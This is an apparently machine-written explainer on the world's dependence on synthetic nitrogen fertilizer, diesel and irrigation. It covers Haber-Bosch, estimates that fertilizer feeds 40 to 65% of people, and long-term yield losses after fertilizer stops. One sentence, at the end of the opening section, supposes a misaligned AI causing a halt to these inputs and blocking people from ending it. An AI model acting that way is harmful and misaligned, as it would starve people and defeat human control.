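# Dependence of world food production on synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, diesel and electrified irrigation

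## What does a modern harvest depend on?

Modern grain farming relies on industrial inputs that farmers in 1900 mostly did without. The main ones are synthetic nitrogen (fertilizer made from ammonia, such as urea or ammonium nitrate), diesel for tractors and harvesters, pumped water on irrigated land, and pesticides against weeds, insects and fungal disease. Synthetic nitrogen, nearly all of which is made from natural gas or coal, has the widest reach. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021) repeats an estimate that it sustains around half of the world's population.

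In 1950 an average hectare of American maize received less than 8 kg of nitrogen and yielded less than 2.5 tonnes of grain, according to *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, a 1999 lecture by Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and food. By 1999 an average hectare received 140 kg and yielded 8 tonnes. Nitrogen explains only part of the gain, since over the same years farmers switched entirely to hybrid seed and applied about ten times as much phosphorus and potassium. But seed and fertilizer worked together. Norman Borlaug, who bred many of the new wheats, compared the high-yielding varieties to a catalyst and fertilizer to the fuel.

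### Why crops need nitrogen, and where it came from before 1913

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins, DNA and chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures sunlight. *Recent Advances in Agronomic and Physio-Molecular Approaches for Improving Nitrogen Use Efficiency* reports that healthy plants are 3 to 4% nitrogen, a much higher share than for other nutrients. A crop short of nitrogen grows smaller, paler leaves, captures less light and produces less grain.

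Air is 78% nitrogen, but crops cannot use it in that form because they cannot break the strong triple bond between the two atoms of each nitrogen molecule. Their roots take up nitrogen almost entirely as ammonium or nitrate. Chemists call the conversion of nitrogen gas into such compounds fixation. Lightning accounts for about 1% of the world total, according to the IEA, and certain bacteria fix far more.

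Some of those bacteria live in nodules on the roots of legumes such as beans, peas and clover, and for centuries farmers rotated legumes with grain to add nitrogen to the soil. But a field under clover grew no wheat that year. Farmers also spread manure, and Cato the Elder told Roman landowners to "save carefully goat, sheep, cattle, and all other dung". *Unlocking bacterial potential to reduce farmland N2O emissions* cites this line as a sign of how severely nitrogen limited crops until the mid-twentieth century. Manure adds no new nitrogen, however. It moves nitrogen from the land where the animals fed to the grain field, which gradually depletes the pasture.

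Crops can also draw nitrogen from the soil. Between 95 and 99% of the potentially available nitrogen in soil is in organic matter (plant and animal residues and living organisms), according to *New Insights into the Transcriptional Regulation of Genes*. Microbes break this matter down and slowly release ammonium and nitrate, so an unfertilized field still yields something, and a field that loses its fertilizer does not fail at once.

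A farm that returns its wastes to the soil can maintain its fertility, but a much larger crop needs nutrients from outside. Ekstrand (1920) made this point in *Award ceremony speech*, when he presented the Nobel Prize for the synthesis of ammonia. For most of the nineteenth century, those nutrients came from South America. According to *Stable Isotope Biogeochemistry of Seabird Guano Fertilization*, traders shipped 20 million tons of guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, to Europe and North America between 1848 and 1875. Then prices rose and the deposits ran down. Chilean nitrate, a mineral salt from the desert, had begun to arrive in quantity in the 1840s and outlasted the guano. Scientists at first disagreed about whether farmers needed mineral nitrogen fertilizer. In Germany, the agronomist Carl Sprengel rightly advocated it, while the more famous chemist Justus von Liebig vehemently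 denied around 1850 that it was needed, according to van der Ploeg, Schweigert and Bachmann (2001) in *Use and Misuse of Nitrogen in Agriculture*.

All these shipments supplied very little nitrogen compared with what crops took from the soil. Smil estimates that the world harvest of 1900 contained about 11 million tonnes of nitrogen. Chilean nitrate and ammonium sulfate, a by-product of coke making, supplied less than 0.4 million tonnes, and crops absorbed well under half of that. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes had warned of a serious wheat shortage by 1931 if the number of people eating wheat, then a little over 500 million, kept growing at the same rate. In *The Wheat Problem* (1899), he proposed that chemists prevent the shortage by learning to fix nitrogen from the air.

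### The Haber-Bosch process

Fritz Haber did so in his laboratory at Karlsruhe in July 1909. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned the experiment into an industry, and the first plant opened at Oppau, Germany, in September 1913. The reaction combines one molecule of nitrogen with three of hydrogen:

N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃

The reaction that makes ammonia gives off heat, so low temperatures favor ammonia, but nitrogen's triple bond then breaks far too slowly to be useful. Heating the gases speeds up the reaction but also shifts the balance back toward separate nitrogen and hydrogen. High pressure shifts it toward ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two. *Current and future role of Haber–Bosch ammonia in a carbon-free energy landscape* (Smith, Hill and Torrente-Murciano, 2019) describes the working compromise as an iron catalyst at 400 to 450 °C and 150 to 250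 times atmospheric pressure. Even then, only about 15% of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture, draws off the ammonia as a liquid, recompresses the remaining gas and sends it through again.

None of this was easy to build. BASF's chemists tested more than 2,500 catalysts, and one early steel reactor failed after 80 hours, according to the engineers Venkat Pattabathula and Jim Richardson in CEP (2016), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

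The nitrogen in ammonia comes free from the air, so most of the expense is in making the hydrogen. In the usual method, steam reforming, methane from natural gas reacts with steam at 850 to 900 °C to give hydrogen and carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide then reacts with more steam to give carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. The plant removes the carbon dioxide, some of which is used to make urea. Natural gas is both the raw material and the furnace fuel. The IEA reports that the world made 185 million tonnes of ammonia in 2020, 72% of it from natural gas and 26% from coal. About 70% of ammonia goes into fertilizer.

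Making an average tonne of ammonia took 41 gigajoules of energy. Smil's hectare of maize needs 140 kg of nitrogen, which requires about 170 kg of ammonia. Making that much ammonia takes about 7 gigajoules, roughly the energy in 190 liters of diesel. This excludes the energy another factory uses to turn the ammonia into urea.

A conventional plant has to run continuously. Waste heat from the hydrogen stage makes the steam that drives the big compressors, so no stage can run for long without the others. Smith and colleagues conclude that plants with long chains of compressors, this much shared heat and sensitive catalysts can only operate in a steady state. The gas supply must therefore be uninterrupted. Electricity makes up only about 1% of the energy an efficient gas-fed plant uses, but its motors and control equipment need it. After a shutdown, operators burn fuel and vent gas for hours,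 sometimes days, before production resumes, according to a consultant's report for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. A short interruption therefore wastes fuel and loses a few days' output, but it does not reduce the harvest if stored fertilizer reaches farmers on time.

Ammonia plants have also grown too large for village workshops to replace. Oppau could make 30 tonnes a day. A single-line plant built in Texas in the mid-1960s made 544 tonnes, and the largest designs now reach 3,300. Pattabathula and Richardson note in CEP that most companies would rather build one big plant near cheap raw materials and ship the product than build many small ones near farms. A typical modern plant makes more than 1,000 tonnes a day and lasts about 50 years, according to Cardiff University's *NH3 Explainer* (2024). At 140 kg of nitrogen per hectare, 1,000 tonnes of ammonia is enough to fertilize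 nearly 6,000 hectares of maize.

Farmers came to depend on ammonia plants fairly recently. Germany used ammonia for explosives in the First World War, and fertilizer use spread only slowly between the wars. In 1950, fewer than half of American maize fields received any inorganic nitrogen, and in China it made up less than 2% of the nitrogen reaching crops. Smil found that by the late 1990s more than 99% of American maize fields received it, and it made up 75% of the nitrogen reaching China's crops.

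### One hectare of maize through a year

On a hectare of irrigated maize in Nebraska, in the dry middle of the United States, a tractor prepares the ground in April. The farmer also applies part of the nitrogen that month, perhaps as ammonia injected into the soil, and plants between late April and mid-May. The seed is usually coated with fungicide and insecticide, and the farmer applies herbicide at about the time of planting, before the weeds come up.

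By June the plants are knee-high and entering their fastest growth. The farmer applies the rest of the nitrogen between the rows and sprays the weeds again. By the time the crop flowers in mid-July, it has taken up roughly two-thirds of the nitrogen it will hold.

Flowering is also when water matters most. Each silk on the young ear leads to one possible kernel, and drought in those two or three weeks stops many kernels from forming. An electric or diesel pump supplies water through July and August, with breaks when it rains. If leaf disease or insects appear, the farmer sprays again. From late September into November, a combine harvests the grain, trucks haul it away and gas-fired dryers make it dry enough to store. The tractor, sprayer, combine and trucks all burn diesel, so the hectare needs diesel in nearly every month from April to November.

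A farmer who misses one of these windows can rarely make up the loss later, because the plant goes through each stage only once. The number of kernels is already set by August, so nitrogen applied then cannot increase it. Water after a dry flowering can fatten the surviving kernels but cannot add new ones, and weeds that escape control in May have already taken light and nutrients from the crop by July. Autumn frost would kill most plants resown in midsummer before they ripened. Farmers can delay harvest the longest, perhaps by a few weeks, although stalks fall over and ears drop in the meantime.

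A surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. Agronomists call this the law of the minimum, because the input that is scarcest relative to the crop's needs sets the yield. For example, a full dose of nitrogen does little for an irrigated field if the pump stops in July.

The effects of a halt therefore depend heavily on its date. If fertilizer deliveries ended on August 1, the maize in the field would be fine because it already has its nitrogen, and the first poor crop would come in about fourteen months later. If diesel ended on that date instead, the maize would ripen normally, but most of it would stay in the field because harvesters would have no fuel. Farmers in England sow winter wheat in autumn, fertilize it between about February and May and cut it in August, so the fertilizer halt would affect their harvest twelve months later. Rice growers who take two or three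 crops a year from the same paddy would feel it within a few months. Crops are growing somewhere in the world all year, so a global halt would catch different regions at different stages. People everywhere would go on eating the previous harvest for a while, so shops would at first show little sign of the coming shortage.

### Yield, production and food supply

Yield is the number of tonnes of crop harvested per hectare. Production is yield multiplied by the harvested area, so it can fall much further than yield when the harvested area also shrinks. A farm with 100 hectares of maize yielding 8 tonnes each produces 800 tonnes. If a shortage of nitrogen cuts the yield by a quarter, to 6 tonnes, and a shortage of diesel leaves 10 hectares unharvested, production falls by almost a third, to 540 tonnes.

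Food supply, meaning what people can eat, is production plus imports and grain drawn from storage, minus exports, seed, animal feed, fuel and spoilage. Reducing the uses other than food could offset some of a fall in production, but the room to do this varies greatly around the world. Smil calculated that in the mid-1990s people in rich countries had almost 100 g of protein a day available, including about 55 g from animal foods, while people in low-income countries had about 66 g, with only 18 g from animals. He thought harvests some 10% smaller could still provide enough protein for the world if everyone shared equally and ate frugally, but he considered that extremely unlikely. The same percentage loss of grain might therefore reduce beef consumption in a rich country but cause hunger in a poor one.

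Evidence from price shocks probably understates the effect of a physical halt in ammonia production. After natural gas prices rose in 2021, ammonia went from 200–300 dollars a tonne to more than 1,000 in Europe, the Middle East and the United States. Idle plants then appeared to be restarting, according to the *Low-Carbon Ammonia Roadmap* (2023) from IEAGHG, a research program on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. High prices tend to bring out extra supply and steer it to whoever can pay. Farmers who cut back can also leave out the last few kilograms per hectare, which add the least to yield because the response to nitrogen flattens as the dose rises. If the plants themselves stopped, higher prices could not bring out more ammonia, and once the warehouses were empty, every farmer's rate would fall to zero.

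Supplies of synthetic nitrogen, diesel, pumped water and pesticides have never all stopped worldwide. If they did, how far would yields fall, and over how many harvests? After a war or natural disaster, people would try to restore supplies, but a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might both cause the halt and prevent people from ending it.

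## How is it worked out that synthetic nitrogen feeds half of humanity?

Researchers have to calculate how many people synthetic nitrogen feeds, rather than count them, because almost everyone eats some food grown with it and some grown without it. Some estimate how many people farms could have supported if ammonia factories had never existed. Others trace nitrogen from the factory to the plate, or compare fertilized plots with unfertilized ones. Estimates tend to fall between 40 and 50% of the world's population, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). Each result depends heavily on one or two assumptions, and replacing them with other reasonable ones can change it by 10 percentage points or more.

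### A century without ammonia plants

The widely quoted estimate that synthetic nitrogen feeds 48% of humanity comes from Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*. They estimated that an average hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assumed that without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would still have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. By their estimate, farming at that lower productivity could not have fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008, so they credited fertilizer with feeding those people.

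As a rough calculation, raising 1.9 people per hectare by 20% gives 2.3. The actual figure for 2008 was 4.3, so farms could have fed about 53% of the population without synthetic nitrogen, and the other 47% depended on it.

The result depends almost entirely on the 20% gain assumed from other improvements. The dependent share would be 56% if those improvements had added nothing and 34% if they had added 50%. Good evidence for any particular value is hard to find, because farmers adopted new varieties and fertilizer together. People short of food would probably have plowed more grassland and forest, which would lower the share.

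Erisman and colleagues also calculate that fertilizer supported around 4 billion of the people born between 1908 and 2008, or 42% of all births. That total includes people who had died by 2008. The 48% of people alive in 2008 whom fertilizer supported numbered a little over 3 billion.

### Following the nitrogen

Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and food production*, started from the nitrogen that crops actually received in the mid-1990s. He estimated that 44 to 51% of it came from synthetic fertilizer. Crops in turn supplied about 85% of the nitrogen in the world's food protein, partly as plant foods and partly as animal feed. The rest came from pasture and fish. Taking the middle of the first range:

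0.475 × 0.85 ≈ 0.40

Synthetic nitrogen therefore supplied about 40% of dietary protein, and Smil concluded that about 40% of people depended on it. An earlier version of the calculation, reported on the blog xefer (2004), used 40% and 75% instead, which multiply to 30%. The blog rounds this up to a third.

Synthetic fertilizer's share of the nitrogen reaching cropland is uncertain because some of the nitrogen in manure and crop residues originally came from fertilizer. In Smil's accounts, cropland received about 170 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. Synthetic fertilizer supplied 78 million, nitrogen-fixing bacteria 33 million, and recycled manure and crop residues 32 million. The rest was deposited from the air or came in irrigation water and seed. Einarsson (2024), in *Nitrogen in the Food System*, separates new nitrogen, fixed from the air, from recycled nitrogen. Counting only new nitrogen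 raises the synthetic share of the input from 46 to 57%, and the share of people who depend on synthetic fertilizer from about 40 to 48%.

Another correction lowers the estimate instead. Smil's calculation treats a kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen as equal to a kilogram from any other source, but crops take up a smaller share of fertilizer nitrogen. They recovered about half of all the nitrogen that reached the fields, but typically well under half of the fertilizer nitrogen, and as little as 30% in Asian rice. If crops took up 40% of the fertilizer nitrogen, it supplied 31 of the 85 million tonnes of nitrogen they absorbed, and only about 31% of dietary protein. This is probably too low, because some of the fertilizer nitrogen that one crop does not take up stays in the soil and feeds later crops.

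Smil also checked his answer against 1900, when farmers using almost no nitrogen fertilizer fed 1.625 billion people from about 850 million hectares. At the same yields, the 1.5 billion hectares farmed a century later would have fed 2.9 billion people, or 3.2 billion with food from grazing and fisheries. That was just over half of the 6 billion then alive, and they would have eaten mostly plants. On the average diet of the late 1990s, the same farming would have fed only 2.4 billion, or 40%.

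That last 40% is the share of people who could have eaten, so 60% could not have. The comparison with 1900 thus implies that 47 to 60% of people depended on advances made since then. Those advances include better seed, machinery and other fertilizers as well as nitrogen, so the comparison overstates the effect of nitrogen alone.

### Yields with and without fertilizer

Researchers measure the effect of fertilizer more directly in field trials, by growing the same crop with and without it and attributing the difference in yield to fertilizer. If the yield is 8 tonnes per hectare with fertilizer and 5 without, fertilizer accounts for 3 of the 8 tonnes, or 38%. In 2005 the agronomist W. M. Stewart and three colleagues reviewed long-term trials and concluded that commercial fertilizer accounts for at least 30 to 50% of crop yield. Erisman and colleagues cite this result as nitrogen's share of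 the *increase* in yields, which would be a much smaller amount. If yields double and nitrogen accounts for half of the increase, it accounts for only a quarter of the crop.

The trials don't depend on guesses about history, but their yield results can show what share of humanity fertilizer feeds only if the plots resemble the world's farms. Commercial fertilizer also contains phosphorus and potassium, so not all of the extra yield comes from nitrogen. The length of a trial also matters, because unfertilized soil loses nutrients slowly.

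### A simple nitrogen budget

Smil's figures for the mid-1990s also show how much nitrogen is lost between the field and the plate. They cover only land that grows food and feed, so the total is a little below 170 million tonnes.

| Stage | Nitrogen (million tonnes a year) | Share of input |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches cropland | 160 | 100% |
| Leaves the field in food and feed crops | 53 | 33% |
| Ends up in plant and animal foods | 21 | 13% |

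Factories supplied 75 million of the 160 million tonnes of nitrogen that went onto fields each year. Much of the nitrogen that did not end up in the harvest escaped into air and water. The largest loss after harvest was in livestock, which turned 33 million tonnes of nitrogen in feed into only about 5 million tonnes in meat, eggs and milk. Food from crops contained 21 million tonnes of nitrogen, and pasture and fish added about 4 million, for a total of 25 million tonnes, or almost 75 g of protein per person per day. For each person, about 28 kg of nitrogen went onto fields each year, 13 kg of it synthetic, and 3.7 kg ended up in food from crops.

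Now suppose that the synthetic nitrogen had never been there and everything else had stayed the same. The other 85 million tonnes would have put 11 million tonnes into food. With pasture and fish, that makes 15 of the original 25 million tonnes, enough for 61% of the population at the same diet. The remaining 39% are the people whom synthetic nitrogen "feeds". Changing one or two numbers in this budget changes the answer a great deal:

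| Change to the budget | Share of people who depend on synthetic nitrogen |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Protein supply rises from 75 to 84 g a day | 46% |
| A quarter more of the nitrogen on fields reaches food | 28% |
| Protein supply falls to 60 g a day | 24% |
| Supply falls to 60 g and a quarter more nitrogen reaches food | 10% |

Cutting waste, like eating a more frugal diet, reduces the amount of food farmers need to grow. Smil estimated that people in rich countries wasted about 30% of the food available to them. In Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*, Paolo Gabrielli and Lorenzo Rosa, who study energy and food systems, give the 84 g in the table as the current global median intake and roughly 50 g as the recommended intake. A supply of 60 g could therefore be enough if people shared it evenly and wasted little.

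### Newer estimates

Gabrielli and Rosa also made their own estimate, starting from the 107 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen that farmers used in 2019. For each country, they allowed for the nitrogen that crops fail to take up, the losses between farm and fork, and the amount of protein people eat. They concluded that synthetic nitrogen fed 3.8 billion people, about half of humanity.

A single calculation using world averages gives a somewhat higher figure. About 20% of the nitrogen in fertilizer, or 21 million tonnes, reaches people. At 84 g of protein a day, a person needs 4.9 kg of nitrogen a year, so this would be enough for about 4.4 billion people. Like Smil's, both calculations are based on the nitrogen that farmers used and do not account for what they would have done without it.

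Harchaoui and Chatzimpiros (2019), in *The nitrogen operating space of world food production*, estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed a much higher share, 65% of the world's population in 2013. Their "operating space" is the range of food output and nitrogen pollution that different ways of farming would produce on today's agricultural land. They modeled the flow of nitrogen through cropland, pasture and livestock, then removed industrial fertilizer. At present efficiency, and with the same share of grain going to animals, the land could barely feed 3 billion people. This is partly because manure returns nitrogen to crops, so a smaller harvest also means less feed, less manure and less nitrogen for the next harvest.

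Population growth explains only part of the gap between Smil's 40% and the 65% estimated by Harchaoui and Chatzimpiros, who call the two figures consistent because the population had grown by 30% in between. If 60% of people in the mid-1990s did not need synthetic nitrogen and everyone added since then did, the dependent share would have risen to 54%. The other 11 percentage points must come from differences in method.

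The 65% figure depends on how wastefully farms use nitrogen. In 2013, only 24% of the nitrogen entering agriculture ended up in food. In the model, raising that share to 50% would allow the same land to feed 6.7 billion people without industrial fertilizer, more than nine-tenths of the 2013 population.

### Animal feed, overuse and the alternatives

Livestock eat about three-quarters of the nitrogen in the world's crops, according to Einarsson. Critics can fairly object that much of the fertilizer supports meat and milk that people could do without. In Smil's budget, people get about 1.5 million tonnes of nitrogen in animal foods from 10 million tonnes in feed, compared with about 7 million from the same amount in food crops. People would therefore depend less on fertilizer if they ate more of their crops directly.

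*Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use* (Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, 2023) found that today's agricultural land could feed about 8 to 20 billion people with unlimited industrial fertilizer and about 3 to 14 billion without it. The estimate of nearly 14 billion assumes very efficient farming and a diet with about 20% of its protein from animals fed on grass and crop residues. If everyone became vegan, the number would fall to 6.6 billion, because grazing animals would no longer bring nitrogen from pasture to cropland in their manure. So without synthetic nitrogen, giving up grain-fed meat would help, but giving up all livestock would make the shortage worse.

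Feed probably also explains much of the difference between the 2023 and 2019 results. With no fertilizer and no gain in efficiency, the 2023 model supports about 5 billion people on today's mix of plant and animal protein, compared with barely 3 billion in the 2019 model. Animals appear to eat almost no crops other than residues in the 2023 case, but they still eat nearly half of the grain in the 2019 case.

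Overuse of fertilizer also weakens the claim. Smil estimated that rich countries, which used about 35% of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still feed themselves adequately. That would have reduced world use by about 18 to 23%, though it would also have reduced those countries' grain exports. The newer figures from Rural 21 show similar waste in China, where farmers use about 51 kg of synthetic nitrogen a year for each person the nitrogen feeds, compared with about 25 kg in the United States.

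But even if farmers in one country could use less fertilizer, people elsewhere may still depend on it. Low-income countries used the other 65%, and many of their people still had too little protein. Smil thought that for at least a third of humanity, nitrogen fertilizer made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet. Our World in Data notes that the share of people who need fertilizer for a basic diet may be below 48% in rich countries and above it in poor ones.

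The campaign group Foodrise rejects the fertilizer industry's slogan that it feeds the world. Its *Campaign update Fertilisers* accuses the companies of feeding "their own profits" and polluting water and air. It also cites a 2025 report by the EAT–Lancet Commission, a group of scientists who study diet and the environment, which called for cutting agricultural nitrogen inputs by more than a third. The pollution is real, but it has little bearing on how many people now eat food grown with fertilizer. Farmers would still use a great deal of fertilizer after a cut of that size.

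A harder objection is that legumes and better recycling could have replaced synthetic fertilizer. Recycling alone could not have, because some nitrogen always escapes to air and water and new nitrogen has to replace it. In the mid-1990s people excreted close to 23 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, and returning all of it to the fields would have replaced less than a third of the synthetic fertilizer. Manure was more plentiful, but partly because synthetic fertilizer had been used to grow the animals' feed.

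Legumes do add new nitrogen. Harchaoui and Chatzimpiros calculate that growing fodder legumes on all the world's fallow land would fix another 14 to 18 million tonnes a year, and that converting 5 to 7% of unmanaged grassland to fodder legumes would add 37 million. Together this is about half the synthetic nitrogen farmers now use. In their model, these legumes combined with much higher efficiency could feed 9.8 billion people without industrial fertilizer, which is more than are now alive.

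To get there, crops would have to take up 70% of the nitrogen on their fields, compared with under 40% in 2013, and farmers would have to return 70% of manure nitrogen to cropland instead of 24%. Only five countries, among them the United States, France and Denmark, have combined high yields with crop nitrogen uptake above 65%, and they did it with synthetic fertilizer. The share of manure that farmers recycle has probably been falling, because livestock farms have moved away from crop farms. Many of today's organic farms use manure from animals that ate conventionally fertilized feed, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that farming can do without synthetic nitrogen. The alternatives are a good reason to think humanity might have been able to feed itself without the Haber-Bosch process, but they do little to reduce its dependence on the process now.

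### Never having fertilizer and suddenly losing it

Mark Sutton, who worked on the 48% estimate with Erisman, ties it to what people eat now. Fertilizers Europe's *Nitrogen in food production* quotes him as saying that nitrogen allows half of the world's population to be alive "according to current diets". The estimate also compares the real world with one that never had synthetic nitrogen, where population grows more slowly after 1908 and reaches about 3.5 billion by 2008. The gap of 3 billion people opens gradually, without half of humanity starving in any one year. Some of them would have died young, but many would never have been born.

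If ammonia production stopped now, more than 8 billion people would still need food that year. Deaths in the first year might be far below half of the population, so 48% should not be taken as the likely death toll. The first harvests would fall by less than later ones because soils would still hold some nitrogen, and people could also eat stored grain and some of the crops now fed to animals.

In other ways a sudden loss would be worse. In a century without ammonia plants, farmers would have kept their clover rotations, kept livestock close to their grain fields and bred varieties for poorer soil. After a sudden halt, they would have to restore these practices within a few seasons, on farms that now specialize in one or two crops. Seed companies could not quickly multiply enough clover seed for the world's grain land.

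Synthetic nitrogen helps grow nearly everyone's food, not just that of a separate group of 4 billion people, so how a shortage spread would depend on who could still buy or obtain food. Suppose the richer half of a population eats two-thirds of the food and supply falls by 20%. If everyone cuts back equally, each person loses a fifth of their food, but if the richer half eats as much as before, the poorer half loses 60%. The same fall in the harvest could therefore kill few people or very many. How far and how soon harvests fell would depend first on how quickly crops used up the nitrogen left in the soil.

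## How fast do yields fall when nitrogen fertilizer stops?

English wheat yields about 9.1 tonnes per hectare with ample nitrogen. In the first season without nitrogen fertilizer, ordinary farm fields still yield about 5.0 tonnes, a loss of 45%. Plots that have gone without it for generations yield 1.7 tonnes, a loss of 81%. These figures come from *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* (van Grinsven, Ebanyat and colleagues, 2022). The 3.3-tonne difference between the two unfertilized yields comes mostly from nitrogen left in the soil from earlier years. In trials where researchers stopped fertilizing, most of the fall in yield usually came within about four years, and on some fields within two.

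### English wheat in the first season and the long run

The first-season figure comes from 15 trials on commercial wheat fields in England's main arable areas between 1994 and 1998. In each trial, researchers compared seven nitrogen rates, from zero to 280 kg per hectare. The plots that received no nitrogen had been fertilized as usual until then, so the trials measured the effect of the first season without it.

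The long-term figure comes from Broadbalk, a field at the Rothamsted research station north of London and the oldest continuing field experiment in the world. John Bennet Lawes, who made his money in fertilizer, sowed it with wheat in autumn 1843 and ran it with the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert. They wanted to know how much wheat such land could yield, for how long, and which nutrients would run short first, according to Poulton, Johnston and colleagues in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*. Most strips of the field have had a fixed treatment since 1852. The early results helped to refute Liebig's claim that crops could get enough nitrogen from the air.

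The 1.7 tonnes is an average for 1985 to 2018, and yields in single years ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 tonnes. The wheat grew in rotation with other crops and received potassium, magnesium and pesticides. The 81% loss therefore comes only from the lack of nitrogen fertilizer, on a farm that otherwise runs normally.

Lawes and Gilbert did not randomize or repeat their treatments as modern researchers would, which limits the statistical analysis. Still, the strips are about 300 meters long, and Poulton and colleagues are confident that the differences are real. A bigger weakness is that the comparison is between one field and 15 others, so some of the gap between 5.0 and 1.7 tonnes may come from differences in soil or previous crops. But with ample nitrogen, both sets of plots yielded 9.1 tonnes, so they are probably similar in most other ways.

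Better seed has done little to raise wheat yields without fertilizer. Broadbalk plots that receive no fertilizer at all have yielded between 0.5 and 1.5 tonnes per hectare for 150 years, with no lasting rise or fall. Over the same period, the yield of well-fertilized wheat in rotation rose fivefold. So after a long halt in fertilizer use, even farmers with the newest varieties could harvest little more than farmers did in the nineteenth century.

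### A formula for the long-term response

From the Broadbalk results, van Grinsven and colleagues derived a curve for the long-term response:

Yr = −1.354 × 10⁻⁵ N² + 7.291 × 10⁻³ N

Yr is the yield as a share of the maximum. N is the nitrogen available to the crop in kilograms per hectare, including both fertilizer and the nitrogen that the field gets from other sources. On the unfertilized plots, those other sources supply about 30 kg a year. Roughly 20 kg falls from the air, in rain and dust or as gas, and bacteria living free in the soil fix about 10 kg. Putting 30 into the formula gives:

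Yr = −0.012 + 0.219 ≈ 0.21

The crop reaches 21% of its maximum, or 1.9 tonnes per hectare, close to the 1.7 tonnes actually measured.

The squared term makes the curve flatten as nitrogen increases. For example, a farmer who applies 190 kg, bringing the available nitrogen to 220 kg, gets 95% of the maximum yield. Halving the fertilizer would eventually lower the yield to 70% of the maximum, and stopping it would lower the yield to 21%. Stopping therefore reduces the harvest by about three times as much as halving.

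The formula also implies that the commercial fields had roughly 90 kg of available nitrogen in their first season without fertilizer, when they yielded 5.0 tonnes, or 55% of the maximum. That is 60 kg more than the unfertilized Broadbalk plots had, and most of it was presumably left over from earlier fertilizer and crop residues.

Even the 30 kg might shrink during a worldwide halt. Rothamsted Research's *Broadbalk handout 2024* (2024) puts the nitrogen that the field now receives from the air at 20 to 25 kg per hectare a year. Much of this kind of nitrogen comes from engine exhaust or from ammonia released by fertilized fields and manure, so the supply would decline if fertilizer and diesel both stopped. If it halved, the crop would have about 20 kg of nitrogen, and the formula gives a yield of 1.3 tonnes.

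### How low yields settle on other soils

Broadbalk is close to the worst case. van Grinsven and colleagues found that a single, slightly steeper curve fits 25 long-term experiments with wheat, maize and barley in Europe, Asia and North America. What differs between sites is mainly the maximum yield and how much nitrogen the field supplies without fertilizer. At 30 kg the pooled curve gives 25% of the maximum yield, and at 60 kg it gives 46%. The yields that van Grinsven and colleagues list for individual sites vary accordingly:

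| Site | Crop | Yield without nitrogen (t/ha) | Highest yield (t/ha) | Share of highest yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbalk, England | Wheat | 1.7 | 9.1 | 19% |
| Speyer, Germany | Barley | 1.5 | 5.5 | 26% |
| Lancaster, Wisconsin | Maize | 3.3 | 9.1 | 36% |
| Grabow, Poland | Wheat | 2.8 | 6.8 | 41% |
| Punjab, India | Wheat | 2.6 | 5.7 | 45% |
| Changping, China | Maize | 3.8 | 7.8 | 49% |
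| Madrid, Spain | Wheat | 2.5 | 3.6 | 70% |

At the median site, wheat, maize or barley without nitrogen yielded about 45% of the maximum. A long-term loss of 50 to 60% is therefore more typical than Broadbalk's 81%. Wheat near Madrid loses the least, probably because lack of water limits yields even with fertilizer.

Some of these yields may still have been falling, however. Several of the German trials had run for less than ten years when researchers measured the yields, while Broadbalk had run for more than 140. In southwestern China, wheat fell to Broadbalk's level much sooner. *Long-Term Nitrogen Fertilization Increases Soil Organic Carbon and Wheat Yields* (Iqbal, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 21-year trial on the thin purple soils of Sichuan, fertilized wheat yielded 436% more than unfertilized wheat, so the unfertilized yield was only about 19% of the fertilized one.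 The unfertilized plots had also gone without phosphorus and potassium, so nitrogen may not account for the whole loss.

Estimates based only on the first-year response leave out much of the eventual fall in yields. When van Grinsven and colleagues put their long-term curve into an earlier calculation of world maize production, the calculated harvest was about 20% smaller for the same amount of fertilizer. They conclude that current maize production is partly drawing down the soil's nitrogen.

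### Legacy nitrogen

Some of the fertilizer nitrogen that a crop leaves behind washes out of the soil or escapes as gas. Microbes and roots take up another part, called legacy nitrogen, which becomes organic matter when they die and feeds later crops as it decays.

In *The legacy effect of synthetic N fertiliser*, Vonk, Hijbeek and colleagues (2022) measured how fertilizer from earlier years affects crops in nine long-term experiments in Europe and the United States. This required separating the effect of the current year's fertilizer from that of older nitrogen, which researchers can do in two ways. They can apply fertilizer containing nitrogen-15, a rare and slightly heavier form of nitrogen, and measure how much of it ends up in the crop. They can also stop fertilizing a small part of a plot for one season and compare it with the rest.

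In experiments, all in temperate climates, crops recovered an average of 43.8% (± 11 percentage points) of the nitrogen applied in the first season and 66.0% (± 15 percentage points) in the long term. On a field that receives 200 kg every year, the crop would take up about 88 kg from this year's fertilizer and another 44 kg from earlier years' doses. If the fertilizer stopped, the crop would lose the 88 kg immediately and the 44 kg gradually over the following seasons.

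Most of the decline in the soil's supply of nitrogen from past fertilizer seems to happen early. Vonk and colleagues cite British estimates that soil releases 10% of a dose of fertilizer in the second year, 3% of the remainder in the third, and 1% in each later year. A field given 200 kg a year would get 20 kg from last year's dose, about 5 kg at most from the one before, and no more than 2 kg from each older dose. The first crop after a halt would still get the 20 kg, but the second would not. The small amounts from older doses add up, though, and would decline much more slowly. In one old grassland, the grass took up 47% of a labeled dose in the first year and only another 17% over the next 18 years.

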